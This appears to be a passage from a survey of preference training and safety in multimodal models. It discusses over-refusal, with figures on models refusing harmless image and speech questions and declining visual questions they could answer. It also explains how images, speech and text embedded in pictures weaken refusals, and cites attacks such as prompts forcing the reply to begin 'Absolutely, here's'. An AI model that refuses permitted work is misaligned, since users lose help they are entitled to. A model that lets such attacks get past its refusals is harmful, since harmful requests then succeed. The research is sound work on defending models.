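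*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested whether reasoning and answers agree when the prompt includes a false caption. Roughly 10–15% of the outputs gave the correct answer with reasoning that did not support it. Far more outputs followed the caption and gave the wrong answer. These rates apply to misleading prompts and may be much lower for ordinary questions.

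Rewarding only answers does not always make the reasoning less faithful. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), it made the models' written explanations 6.1 percentage points more grounded in the image than those of the untrained models. This may be because visual details help a model answer questions about how images persuade, whereas it can often solve a geometry problem from the text. Training on explanations written by a stronger model improved grounding even more.

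### Weaker refusals

Reasoning training can also erode refusals, because rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems does nothing to preserve them. *SafeMLRM* (2025), by Fang, Wang and colleagues, compares open multimodal reasoning models with their base models and reports that jailbreak attacks, which try to get around a model's refusals, succeeded 37.44% more often on the reasoning models. In 16.9% of cases with unsafe reasoning, the final answer was still safe. Several of these models were trained on written reasoning examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the increase in successful attacks was due to reinforcement learning.

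### Rewards for perception and better reasoning

One remedy is to reward correct perception separately. Vision-SR1 has the model write a description of the picture and then answer again from the description alone. A correct second answer earns extra reward. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) compares Vision-SR1 with plain GRPO on seven benchmarks. For one base model, the average rose from 44.0 to 46.5 with GRPO and to 47.9 with Vision-SR1. For another, it rose from 54.6 to 57.0 with GRPO and to 58.2 with Vision-SR1. The perception reward added a little over one point to GRPO's gain on both models.

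A model can describe an image correctly and then fail to use that description in its reasoning. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) shows a geometry problem in which Vision-SR1 correctly gives an angle as 55° and then uses 125° in the calculation.

Other methods change what the reward covers:

- *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning* asks the model simple factual questions about the picture. The answers earn a reward, and if the model fails this check, training on the reasoning stops for that problem.
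- *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) scores the individual perception steps, so that one misreading does not count against the whole response.
- *PDCR* (2026) separates perception steps from reasoning steps and normalises their rewards within each group, because the many text steps otherwise distort the signal for the few visual ones.
- *ViCrit* (2025) inserts errors into an image caption and rewards the model for finding the wrong words, which a program can check by exact match.

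Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, apply preference training to the reasoning text. They found that answers were usually hallucinated when the reasoning contained hallucinations, and almost never otherwise. They call this link causal, but it could partly reflect the difficulty of the image, since a clear photograph makes both the reasoning and the answer easier.

C3PO first fine-tunes the model on its own reasoning with the least informative 10% of tokens removed. It then builds preference pairs in which the preferred example is the model's reasoning as corrected by another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. The rejected examples are the original reasoning, reasoning about a partly masked image, and reasoning written under an instruction to rely on language habits. One DPO loss compares only the reasoning texts, and a second compares the reasoning together with the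 answer.

C3PO lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object on all five models tested, by 1.7 to 5.4 percentage points. The largest drop was from 40.7% to 35.3%, for Orsta-R1. Each share was measured on 300 images and has a sampling error of nearly three points, so the smaller drops are uncertain. Accuracy on more than 15,000 yes-or-no questions from AMBER also rose on every model, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. RLAIF-V, designed for models without long reasoning, gave mixed results and raised R1-Onevision's share of hallucinated captions from 36.7% to 39.0%.

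Training on the reasoning alone would probably not have been enough. Orsta-R1's share was 37.3% without the loss on the reasoning and 39.7% without the loss on reasoning and answer together.

### Unified models

A unified model needs preference training for both its answers and its images. In one design, the network generates images one token at a time from a fixed codebook, so GRPO and DPO work as they do for text. In the other, a language model directs a diffusion or flow component, which must be trained with a method such as Flow-GRPO or Diffusion-DPO.

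In X-Omni and BLIP3o-NEXT, which Wu and colleagues list among recent unified models, a language model predicts image tokens and a diffusion component turns them into an image. Their developers apply GRPO to the token predictions, which avoids reinforcement learning on the denoising steps.

*T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains Janus-Pro to reason by writing a short plan of the image before it generates the image tokens. Several reward models score the finished image, and GRPO uses the combined score to train both the planning and the image generation. Jiang and colleagues report improvements of 13% on T2I-CompBench and 19% on WISE, which tests prompts that require general knowledge. For the prompt "the flower of the country where Amsterdam is located", for example, the plan can name a tulip.

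The rewards resemble those that produced structural artifacts in Hong and colleagues' experiments on Janus-Pro. The rewards also compare the image with the prompt, not the plan, so the image may not follow all of the plan. Han and colleagues conclude from their survey that researchers need to check such plans against the finished output.

*HermesFlow* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains image understanding and generation on linked preference pairs. Given an image and its caption, the unified model Show-o writes several descriptions of the image and generates several images from the caption. HermesFlow selects a better and a worse description by similarity to the original caption, and a better and a worse image by the model's answers to questions about its own images. It trains the model on both pairs with a single DPO objective, then uses the improved model to generate pairs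 for the next round. Yang and colleagues report gains in both abilities. However, because the model helps judge its own images, it may never learn to properly draw objects it cannot recognise.

### Whether one ability helps the other

The published results mostly favour training image understanding and generation together. In *Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Jiang, Si and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller Janus-Pro model on both tasks at once and then on each separately. They report average improvements of 7% on three image-generation tests and 23% on nine understanding tests. In a preliminary comparison, joint training did better than separate training.

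UAE, another model that Wu and colleagues list, connects the two abilities more directly. It describes an image, redraws it from the description, and is rewarded for how similar the two images are. A detailed description helps the drawing, and a better drawing makes it easier to measure how much the details help. But the reward doesn't require the description to be useful to a person, so two parts trained together could end up using wording that only they can interpret reliably.

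These gains do not prove that learning to draw improves vision, because Ye and colleagues' grey-image experiment shows that scores on visual questions can rise a lot without any visual training. A stricter test would be to train identical models, one on drawing alone, one on questions with their images, and one on questions with grey images, then compare them on tasks that require finding something in a picture. Tests that cover only the rewarded skills can also easily miss harm to other abilities.

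### What developers disclose

Developers of leading multimodal models publish much less about their preference training than these research teams do. Sarch and colleagues note that the strongest visual reasoning models rely on private data and undisclosed rewards. Even Qwen3-VL, whose weights are public, came without its reinforcement learning code or datasets.

OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that GPT-4o's image generator is an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT. It also said that the chat model can refuse requests and that filters check prompts and images. In its launch announcement, OpenAI credits "aggressive post-training" for part of the quality but doesn't give the rewards or the effect of each stage. Wu and colleagues title their account of the architecture of closed image generators "A Speculative Reading".

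Outside researchers can measure a deployed product's hallucinations, refusals and image quality, but cannot tell whether a result comes from preference training, a prompt rewriter or a filter. Open weights let them study the finished model more closely. They also need the checkpoint from just before preference training to find out what it changed, and the data and rewards to test why.

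## Paired tests of safety in text, images and speech

Multimodal models learn most of their refusals from text because unsafe images and recordings are harder to collect for training, as *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) notes. Researchers test whether these refusals carry over to images and speech by giving a model the same harmful request in all three forms and comparing the answers.

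### Checking that the model understood

A model that misreads a picture or mishears a recording may give a harmless answer by accident. To exclude such cases, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, also ask the model a harmless question about what it sees or hears. They then calculate

harmful-answer rate = harmful answers to understood requests / all understood requests

Suppose a model understands all of 100 typed requests and answers 20 of them harmfully. When the same requests are spoken, it understands only 60 and answers 15 of those harmfully. Speech looks safer if all 100 requests are counted, with a harmful-answer rate of 15% compared with 20% for text. Among the requests the model understood, however, the rate is 25% for speech and 20% for text.

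This check can mislead because the 60 understood recordings may contain the simpler requests. The fairest comparison uses only requests that the model understood in every form. A model can also describe a picture correctly and still miss the harmful purpose of the request. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in 972 pairs of text-only and multimodal requests. Two commercial models judged that at least 97% of the unsafe pairs had the same intent. When the tested models did not refuse a multimodal request, 83% to 98% of their answers addressed the harmful intent at least partly. Misunderstanding therefore explains little of the gap in that study.

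### Text and images

In early open models, adding any picture, even a blank one, could weaken refusals. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,110 harmful requests that make sense without a picture. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of them as text alone, 61.5% when a harmless photograph came with the text, and 56.9% when the image was blank. A blank image adds no meaning, so the presence of an image was enough to cause most of the increase.

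Newer open models mostly lack this weakness. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 472 harmful intents combined with different images and questions. The table shows averages calculated from their results.

| Text | Image | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | None | 92.6% |
| Harmful request | Blank | 92.5% |
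| Harmful request | Harmful picture | 90.9% |
| Neutral question about the image | Harmful request in written words | 87.5% |
| Neutral question about the image | Harmful picture | 65.3% |

When the harmful request is in the text, adding an image barely changes the refusal rate on average, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 91% to 77% when a harmful picture came with the request. Models refuse much less often when only the picture shows the harmful activity, at rates from 10% to 93% depending on the model. Not all of this drop is a safety failure, because a picture rarely specifies a request as exactly as a sentence does. But the models refused far more often when the image contained legible words, so their refusals seem to depend more on harmful language than on harmful scenes.

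Commercial models also refuse less often when a picture carries part of the request. In Zhang and colleagues' pairs, the average refusal rate of four open models was 32 percentage points lower for the multimodal version than for the text version. The drop was 26 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and 22 points for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. *CSR-Bench* (2026) found smaller differences in five open models. Four had safety scores 9 to 14 points lower with multimodal input, while MiniCPM-4.5 scored 5 points higher.

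Wording may account for part of these gaps. When a picture carries the dangerous part of a request, the accompanying sentence is usually milder than the text-only version. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) changes only the wording, keeping the unsafe image and the intent fixed. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, explicitly harmful wording moved the internal signals strongly towards refusal, although signals for the rest of the meaning hardly changed. If a paired test changes both the input type and the wording, researchers cannot attribute the whole difference to the image.

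### Speech and combined inputs

Speech allows a closer match, because a speech generator can read the typed request word for word. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, did this for 1,400 harmful requests, using one synthetic voice so that accent and emotion could not affect the result. They report that safety was lower in speech than in text by about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal, a relative loss called cross-modal safety inconsistency.

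These percentages are hard to interpret because Aloufi and colleagues publish neither the formula nor the results for text. Qwen2-Audio refused or replied harmlessly to 88% of spoken requests. Even if all its answers to typed requests had been safe, the drop would be only 12%, so the 31% must refer to something narrower. If it refers to refusals, which made up 46% of the answers to speech, the refusal rate for text would be about 67%, a large gap. If it refers to harmful answers, which made up 11%, the rate for text would be about 9%, a small gap. In a small check, the model judge also gave the same safety label as a human in only 68% of cases.

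*AHELM* (2025), a broad test of audio models, reports refusal rates for one set of spoken jailbreak requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53.3% of them, and the open model Qwen2.5-Omni refused 51.1%. OpenAI's audio models resisted the attacks much better, but this is weak evidence of general safety. The requests come from an earlier paper, in which they worked against GPT-4o, so OpenAI may have fixed that weakness. The tests ended in June 2025, and they rank models on spoken requests without measuring how the same models respond to typed ones.

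Pan and colleagues cover the most input types. They converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, including generated pictures and videos, written words in images, and synthetic speech with and without noise. Five language models voted on whether each answer was harmful, and people decided the close votes. The models' majority vote matched human judgments on 90% of a sample of 500 answers. The table shows how often six of the eleven tested models gave harmful answers to requests they understood.

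| Model | One input type | Text with an image, video or audio | Text, audio and an image or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |

The first column averages results for text alone with those for images, video and audio alone, so it is not a pure text baseline. Even so, the harmful-answer rate was higher in the second column than in the first for ten of the eleven models. The averages also obscure each model's least safe input form, in which MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave harmful answers to 73% of the requests it understood and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 17%. The least safe form matters most for misuse because the person making the request chooses the form.

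### Shifted internal signals

The best-tested explanation is that safety training teaches a language model to refuse when the vectors it computes at each layer fall in a certain region. If an image moves the vectors for a harmful request out of that region, the model may comply even though it can still refuse the typed version.

Liu and colleagues first found that inputs with and without images form clearly separate clusters inside three models of the LLaVA generation. This is only a correlation, so they also changed the vectors directly. Their method, cross-modality representation manipulation (CMRM), calculates

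h* = h_image + α · ( h_text − h_blank )

Here h_image is the vector for the request with its image, h_text is the vector for the request alone, and h_blank is the vector for the request with a meaningless image. The difference in brackets estimates what the mere presence of an image removed, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to restore.

In a one-dimensional example, a model refuses when a signal exceeds 5. The typed request gives 7, the request with a blank image gives 3, and the request with its real picture gives 3.5. With α = 1, the corrected signal is 3.5 + (7 − 3) = 7.5, so the model refuses again.

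On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correction lowered the share of unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2%, close to the 1.9% for text alone. The model's scores on two tests of ordinary questions fell by about 2 points each. On a second set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers was 12.7% for text alone, 21.5% with images, and 4.6% with images after the correction. The corrected model was safer with images than the original was with text alone, which suggests that the correction makes the model more likely to refuse in general, as well as undoing the effect of the image.

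Zhang and colleagues tested whether the refusal mechanism learned from text still works when a request includes an image. They estimated the boundary of the refusal region from text and moved the vectors for multimodal requests across it. The models then refused even harmless requests. Before the move, the vectors for most unsafe multimodal requests were outside the refusal region, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is intact but images bypass it.

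Other experiments support this account, with some qualifications. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* reports that a correction derived only from text raised Qwen3-VL's refusals of unsafe video requests by 59.4%. But some image and video signals can point towards refusal whether or not the content is harmful, so a careless correction also makes the model refuse harmless inputs. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) traces the loss of refusals in multimodal models to refusal signals that weaken in the middle layers, and restores refusals by strengthening those signals.

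Li and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that produce refusals. Disabling the parts tied to harmful text reduced refusals with every kind of image, while disabling those tied to harmful images had no consistent effect. The models seem to have a compact mechanism for refusing harmful text but no comparable one for harmful images. A correction like CMRM may work by moving image inputs to where the text mechanism can act on them.

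Such corrections don't always close the gap. Pan and colleagues applied a related method, ShiftDC, to MiniCPM-o 2.6, whose harmful-answer rate was 16% for text alone. ShiftDC lowered the rate from 62% to 40% for text with written words in an image, but only from 50% to 45% for text with speech and from 61% to 53% for all three together. Either the shift is only part of the problem in this model, or the method estimates it poorly for more complex inputs.

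### Training on harmless data

Further training, such as the stages after an encoder is added, can weaken a model's refusals even if none of the examples is unsafe. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) measured this in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* by training three finished audio models further on harmless spoken questions and answers. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to 0.2% to 7.7% of spoken requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

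The damage depended heavily on which harmless examples the researchers used. With randomly chosen examples from one dataset, the rate afterwards ranged from 3% to 33%, depending on the model and the amount of data. With the most damaging selection, Kimi-Audio's rate rose from 4.6% to 87.1%. Screening the training data or adding a written safety instruction brought the rates close to zero.

The audio encoders were frozen during training, so the same recording produced the same encoder output before and after. Roh and colleagues therefore place the damage in the language model. Their analysis of its layers indicates that the trained models still detected harmful content but no longer refused it. The experiment shows that training on harmless data can make a model less safe, but not how much of the gap in a newly released model comes from the developer's own training on such data.

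### Inputs missing from safety training

Safety training may also work best on the kinds of input it includes. To test this, Pan and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o 2.6 on different safety datasets. The table shows the share of harmful answers that training on each dataset removed, calculated from the rates before and after.

| Safety data | Text alone | Text with an image | Text with speech | Text, image and speech |
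|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-Harmless (text only) | 63% | 35% | 46% | 35% |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 64% | 78% | 66% | 59% |

Both datasets improved safety most on their own type of input, but also improved it on the others, so refusals transfer in part. When Pan and colleagues converted the training data to match the form of the test, safety improved only slightly more. The gains were still smallest for image and speech together. Missing data cannot fully explain this, and recognising harm from several inputs at once may be harder.

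In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) found that safety training does not reliably extend to signals from image-encoder layers that the model did not use in training.

### How the explanations fit together

The evidence for all three explanations comes from interventions. Liu, Zhang and their colleagues changed the models' internal signals, Roh and colleagues added harmless training, and Pan and colleagues varied the safety data. The explanations can also combine. Safety training on text ties refusals to the signals text produces, but images and speech produce different signals, and later training on harmless data can weaken the refusals themselves.

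In some models, the evidence favours one cause over another. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused almost all of the typed requests that it answered unsafely when they came with a picture, so a general loss of refusals cannot explain its failure. In the audio models, the encoder output did not change during fine-tuning, so a shift in that output cannot explain the new harmful answers. Moving the signals back helps only if the model still has a working refusal mechanism, and a model that has lost it needs new safety training.

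### Newer models

The safety gap between text-only prompts and the same prompts with a blank image has shrunk. Adding a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers by 55 points but made almost no average difference to refusals in the ten newer models that Li and colleagues tested. A larger gap remains when the image carries part of the harmful request, as in the tests of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

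Google's newer models were not consistently safer than their predecessors. On combined audio and visual input, the harmful-answer rate fell from 36.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 28.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but rose from 11.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. The two Pro models refused at similar rates, 67% and 64%, but the older one more often gave a harmless answer when it did not refuse, which refusal rates alone would not show.

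These results do not cover the flagship models released in the second half of 2026. The results for commercial models may reflect filters as well as training.

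## Safety-tuning experiments on vision-language assistants

Refusals that a language model learned from text carry over only partly to images, so researchers have tried to improve them with further training. Most of their experiments use LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose refusals come almost entirely from its language model.

### Image-and-text examples and preference pairs

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLGuard, a dataset with 2,000 training images, of which 977 were harmful, such as hateful memes. For each harmful image, GPT-4V wrote one question and an answer explaining the harm. For each safe image, it wrote a harmless question with an ordinary answer and a harmful question with a refusal. Training on these roughly 3,000 examples and 5,000 ordinary ones took less than an hour on two GPUs.

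Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 87.5% of the harmful questions about safe pictures and 72.6% of the questions about harmful pictures. After training, it answered 0.9% and 0.2%. On FigStep, a test that presents harmful requests as text in an image, the rate fell from 90.4% to zero. The average score on ordinary visual tests rose from 61.4 to 62.8.

After safety training, the model answered fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous. XSTest includes typed questions of this kind, such as how to kill a Python process. The model answered 91.2% of them before training and 80.8% after. When Zong and colleagues left out the 5,000 ordinary examples, it answered only 41.6%, but its visual test scores stayed the same, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the problem.

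*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides 93,258 training examples, each with an image, a question, and a better and a worse answer. Twelve models supplied the answers, and GPT-4V ranked them for harmlessness and helpfulness. The table shows how DPO on different amounts of this data affected LLaVA-1.5-7B. MM-SafetyBench combines harmful requests with related pictures, written keywords or both. The last column gives a helpfulness score on text requests.

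| Preference pairs | Unsafe answers on the team's own test | Successful attacks on MM-SafetyBench | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43.4% | 19.9% | 51.0 |
| 1,000 | 26.0% | 18.8% | 58.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 63.0 |
| 30,000 | 0% | 0.6% | 69.5 |
| 90,000 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 70.0 |

Safety stopped improving at about 30,000 preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues report no significant decline in general ability. More varied answers also improved safety. With 10,000 pairs drawn only from the three safest models, 65% of attacks that told the model to begin with "Absolutely, here's" succeeded, compared with 6.5% when all twelve models contributed. Without bad answers to compare, the model had little chance to learn what to avoid.

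Figures from different studies are hard to compare. Zong and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B, before any safety training, complied with 6% of the plain-text requests in AdvBench, while Zhang and colleagues found that it complied with 98%. Sampling error cannot explain a gap this large, so the two teams must have prompted the model or scored its answers differently.

### Safety data in text only

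Text-only safety data is cheaper to collect because it requires no harmful pictures. Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on an existing set of text-only safety examples, again mixed with 5,000 ordinary ones. The trained model refused every plain AdvBench request but still complied with 87% of FigStep requests. In Pan and colleagues' comparison on MiniCPM-o 2.6, text-only data helped with images, but less than half as much as VLGuard.

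Unlearning gets more out of text. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, minimise

−0.5 · L(harmful answer) + L(refusal) + KL( original model ‖ trained model )

where L is the negative log-probability of an answer to a harmful request, and the KL term covers harmless requests. The minus sign makes harmful answers less likely. Only the language model's weights change, because everything the model receives, including the image, passes through them.

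Text-only unlearning lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful answers to a set of image-and-text attacks from 75.7% to 7.5%. Unlearning with images and text lowered it only to 28.5% and took up to six times as much computation. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that multimodal data offers no benefit. However, the two versions also learned from different requests, and ordinary fine-tuning on a more varied image-and-text dataset lowered the rate to 7.9%. The variety of the requests may therefore explain most of the difference.

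Text-only unlearning also seems shallow. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *One Modality to Forget Them All* that most of the suppressed behaviour returned when they presented the same requests as written words in an image. FigStep, which uses the same trick, also defeated the text-only fine-tuning.

### Safety modules and checks before answering

In *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024) instead add three parts to LLaVA-1.5-7B: trainable safety tokens, a classifier for the type and level of risk, and a second connecting layer that extracts signs of risk from the image. They first train these parts with the rest of the model frozen, then train the language model to use them. The classifier's output determines whether a safety instruction is added to the prompt before the model answers. A service could therefore apply stricter rules for children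 than for adults without retraining the model.

The average score on a red-teaming benchmark, graded by GPT-4 out of 10, rose from 6.39 to 8.18, compared with 7.92 for GPT-4V. The score on pornographic images rose from 1.19 to 7.49. Liu and colleagues report minimal loss of general ability. However, the average does not show how many answers were harmful, and the benchmark also includes misleading questions, where a bad answer is an inaccurate one.

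ETA assesses risk without training. According to *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), it first evaluates the image and text for harmful content and then steers the answer. Writing out more reasoning does not replace such a check, since the open reasoning models that Fang, Wang and colleagues tested were easier to jailbreak than their base models.

### Whether training needs harmful images

Zong and colleagues argue that learning to use images makes a model forget its earlier safety training, so it needs new safety data with images. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, disagree. They replaced VLGuard's images with random harmless ones, and LLaVA-1.5-7B still complied with only 0.2% of MM-SafetyBench requests, the same as with the original images. Replacing the detailed refusals with one stock sentence made no difference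 either. The exception among the four models they tested was a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on Llama 3, which complied with 38% of FigStep requests when trained on the random images and with none when trained on the originals.

Wang and colleagues then removed all the harmful content. They took 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, replaced every answer with a refusal, and added 5,000 ordinary examples. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

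| Training data | Complied, MM-SafetyBench | Complied, FigStep | Refused unsafe typed questions | Answered harmless typed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 96.4% | 100% | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| VLGuard and ordinary examples | 0.2% | 0% | 96.5% | 77.2% |
| VLGuard alone | 0.05% | 0% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Medical refusals and ordinary examples | 5.6% | 0.2% | 82.0% | 90.4% |
| Medical refusals as 5% of full training | 60.1% | 99.8% | 73.0% | 91.2% |

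Refusals made up 29% of the examples in the fourth row, but the model refused almost all of the harmful requests and answered most ordinary questions. If it had only learned to refuse at that rate, it would have complied with about 70% of the harmful requests. Wang and colleagues infer that the model could always recognise the harmful requests. They think ordinary training on images, which contains almost no refusals, had taught it to comply whenever a picture was present.

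After training on the medical refusals, the model's compliance with one set of ordinary requests fell from 100% to 88.4%, compared with 99.0% after VLGuard training, probably because many of the medical questions had asked for descriptions of images. Another model, Yi-VL-6B, scored 66.2% on VizWiz, a test with photographs taken by blind people, but fell to 47.9% after the medical training and 59.3% after VLGuard training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary examples, which came from LLaVA's training data, did not suit Yi-VL-6B. The small loss in performance that Zong and colleagues report may therefore depend on having a model's own training data.

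The best evidence for curated data comes from experiments that mix it into a model's full training on images. Medical refusals had almost no effect on compliance with FigStep, even at 5% of the data. In Zong and colleagues' experiment, VLGuard reduced compliance to zero at only 0.3% of the data. Training on harmful requests therefore seems to help a great deal, even if including harmful pictures mostly does not.

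Text-only training data includes harmful requests, but models trained on it still fail on FigStep. They apparently need training examples in which a refusal accompanies an image, although almost any image works. This conclusion applies only to dangers stated in words, because FigStep and the version of MM-SafetyBench that Wang and colleagues describe put the harmful words in the image, and a model can pass both by reading them.

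### When the danger depends on the combination

Some requests combine a harmless question with a harmless picture, but the two together call for caution. For example, a user might ask for tips on practising cartwheels and attach a photo of the place. If the photo shows a lawn, the model should just give the tips. If it shows the landing at the top of a staircase, the model should first suggest moving somewhere else. MSSBench, a benchmark from 2024, tests this with 1,820 question-image pairs, half showing a safe situation and half an unsafe one. A model that always answers, or one that always urges caution, gets about half of the pairs right.

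The opposite case is an alarming picture with an innocent question, such as a photo of a Halloween shirt covered in fake blood and a question about how to wash it. MOSSBench, also from 2024, has 300 harmless requests of this general kind. In its original tests of 20 models, refusal rates reached 76%, and models that did better on safety tended to refuse more of these requests. Current models may do much better or worse.

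VLGuard doesn't prepare a model for either case. In every example where the model should object, the picture or the question is itself harmful, so no example resembles the staircase case, where neither is. Every harmful picture comes with an explanation of the harm, which could teach a model to object to the shirt.

Stricter safety measures can reduce unsafe answers but make a model refuse more harmless questions. In Wang and colleagues' tests on typed questions, a model tuned on VLGuard with ordinary examples gave the right kind of response 86.9% of the time, averaged over unsafe and harmless questions, compared with 86.2% for one tuned on the medical refusals and 83.8% for the untuned model. The two tuned models differed mainly in which error they made. Tuning on VLGuard without ordinary examples made the model refuse nearly every unsafe question, but the average fell to 75.5%.

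Lin and colleagues measured the same trade-off in speech, using safety prompts instead of training. They paired each harmful spoken request with a similarly worded harmless one, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one. A strict safety prompt raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals of harmful requests from 62.0% to 90.0%, but also raised its refusals of the harmless ones from 21.6% to 63.6%. On a general audio benchmark, refusals rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%, because few of the benchmark's requests resemble harmful ones.

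### Refusing to answer what the model can see

A model might refuse a harmless request because it misread the image, or it might refuse despite reading the image correctly. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) tried to distinguish these cases. They gave three models 2,000 ordinary questions from each of three datasets, with and without an instruction to be safe and cautious and to decline when the image did not provide enough evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B declined 32% of the questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, with the instruction and none without it.

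Gupta and Chakraborty tested whether the image still affected the model's reply by blurring the image heavily and measuring how much the score of the reply's first word changed at each layer. The score depended on the image at every layer, even when the model declined to answer. This shows that the refusal drew on the image, but it doesn't show that the model had the right answer.

A second experiment addresses that point. The researchers calculated the average difference between the internal signals for declined and answered questions, and subtracted it while the model was responding:

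h′ = h − α · ( average when declining − average when answering )

Here h is the signal at one layer and α sets the strength. On VQAv2, Qwen3-VL declined 9% of questions, down from 32%. Correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and wrong ones from 5% to 10%, so most of the additional answers were correct. The change had the most effect in the later layers, after the model had processed much of the image.

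On the other datasets, the recovered answers were less reliable. On GQA, which tests relations between objects, correct answers rose by 10 points and wrong ones by 13. On POPE's yes-or-no questions, correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, which is no better than guessing. The scoring is also flawed, because Gupta and Chakraborty count any reply containing "not visible" as declining. On POPE, that phrase can be a correct "no", for example when the question is whether there is a car in the picture.

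The instruction in this study concerns insufficient evidence, not harm, and the researchers did no safety training. Even so, the VQAv2 result shows that a model can decline a question when it has the information to answer it. This kind of over-refusal comes from how the model responds, not from what it perceives, so a better image encoder would not fix it. The audio models of Roh and colleagues had the opposite problem. After harmless fine-tuning, they still recognised harmful requests but answered them. If recognition and response are partly separate, a small dataset can change how readily a model refuses without teaching it anything new about danger, though it is easy to change this too much.

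### Fixed benchmarks and real use

Safety benchmarks contain a far higher share of harmful requests than most services receive, so they understate the problem of over-refusal. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a model that refuses 97% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest will refuse 97 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten refusals will be mistakes. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, only about 1% of the same model's refusals would be mistakes.

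A fixed test also cannot show how people respond to a refusal. Someone with a harmless question may rephrase it or give up, while an attacker may try again with a different picture. Zong and colleagues found that images optimised against a tuned model's internal workings still made it more harmful, though it remained safer than the original. Public test questions can end up in later training data. A developer could estimate over-refusal in a deployed assistant by having people review a random sample of its refusals. Finding the harmful requests it answered would require a much larger sample, because they are rare.

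## Harmful images and demographic diversity: experiments, audits and incidents

A vision-language assistant can refuse a harmful request in words, but an image generator turns every prompt into a picture. Developers therefore have to change what the generator can draw or add checks around it. Some harmless prompts raise a different problem because they leave out details that the picture will show. The prompt "a doctor" does not specify sex or skin colour, so the generator has to supply both.

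### Four layers of protection

Developers can intervene against harmful images at four points:

- They can filter the training data, so that the model sees few or no harmful images.
- They can change the weights of a trained model, so that it no longer draws certain things.
- They can check the prompt and block or rewrite it before it reaches the generator.
- They can run a classifier on the finished image and withhold it.

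Lamba and colleagues note that a generator can produce explicit or violent images that nobody asked for, so checking prompts is not enough. Checks on prompts and outputs are easy to update, but anyone who downloads an open model can delete them. Filtering the training data has a lasting effect, but it can also remove harmless material. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its filters for sexual and violent images had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in DALL-E 2's training captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI then reweighted the remaining images to restore the balance.

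### Concept erasure

Concept erasure changes the weights so that the model stops drawing one named thing, such as nudity, an artist's style or a celebrity. The best-known method is ESD, which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. It keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains a second copy to match a new target whenever the prompt is the unwanted concept c:

target = ε_ref(x_t, t, ∅) − η · [ ε_ref(x_t, t, c) − ε_ref(x_t, t, ∅) ]

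Here ε_ref is the frozen model's noise prediction, ∅ is the empty prompt and η sets the strength. This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a negative scale, so the trained copy learns to move away from the concept when prompted with the concept's name. The frozen model supplies both predictions, and training needs no dataset of harmful images.

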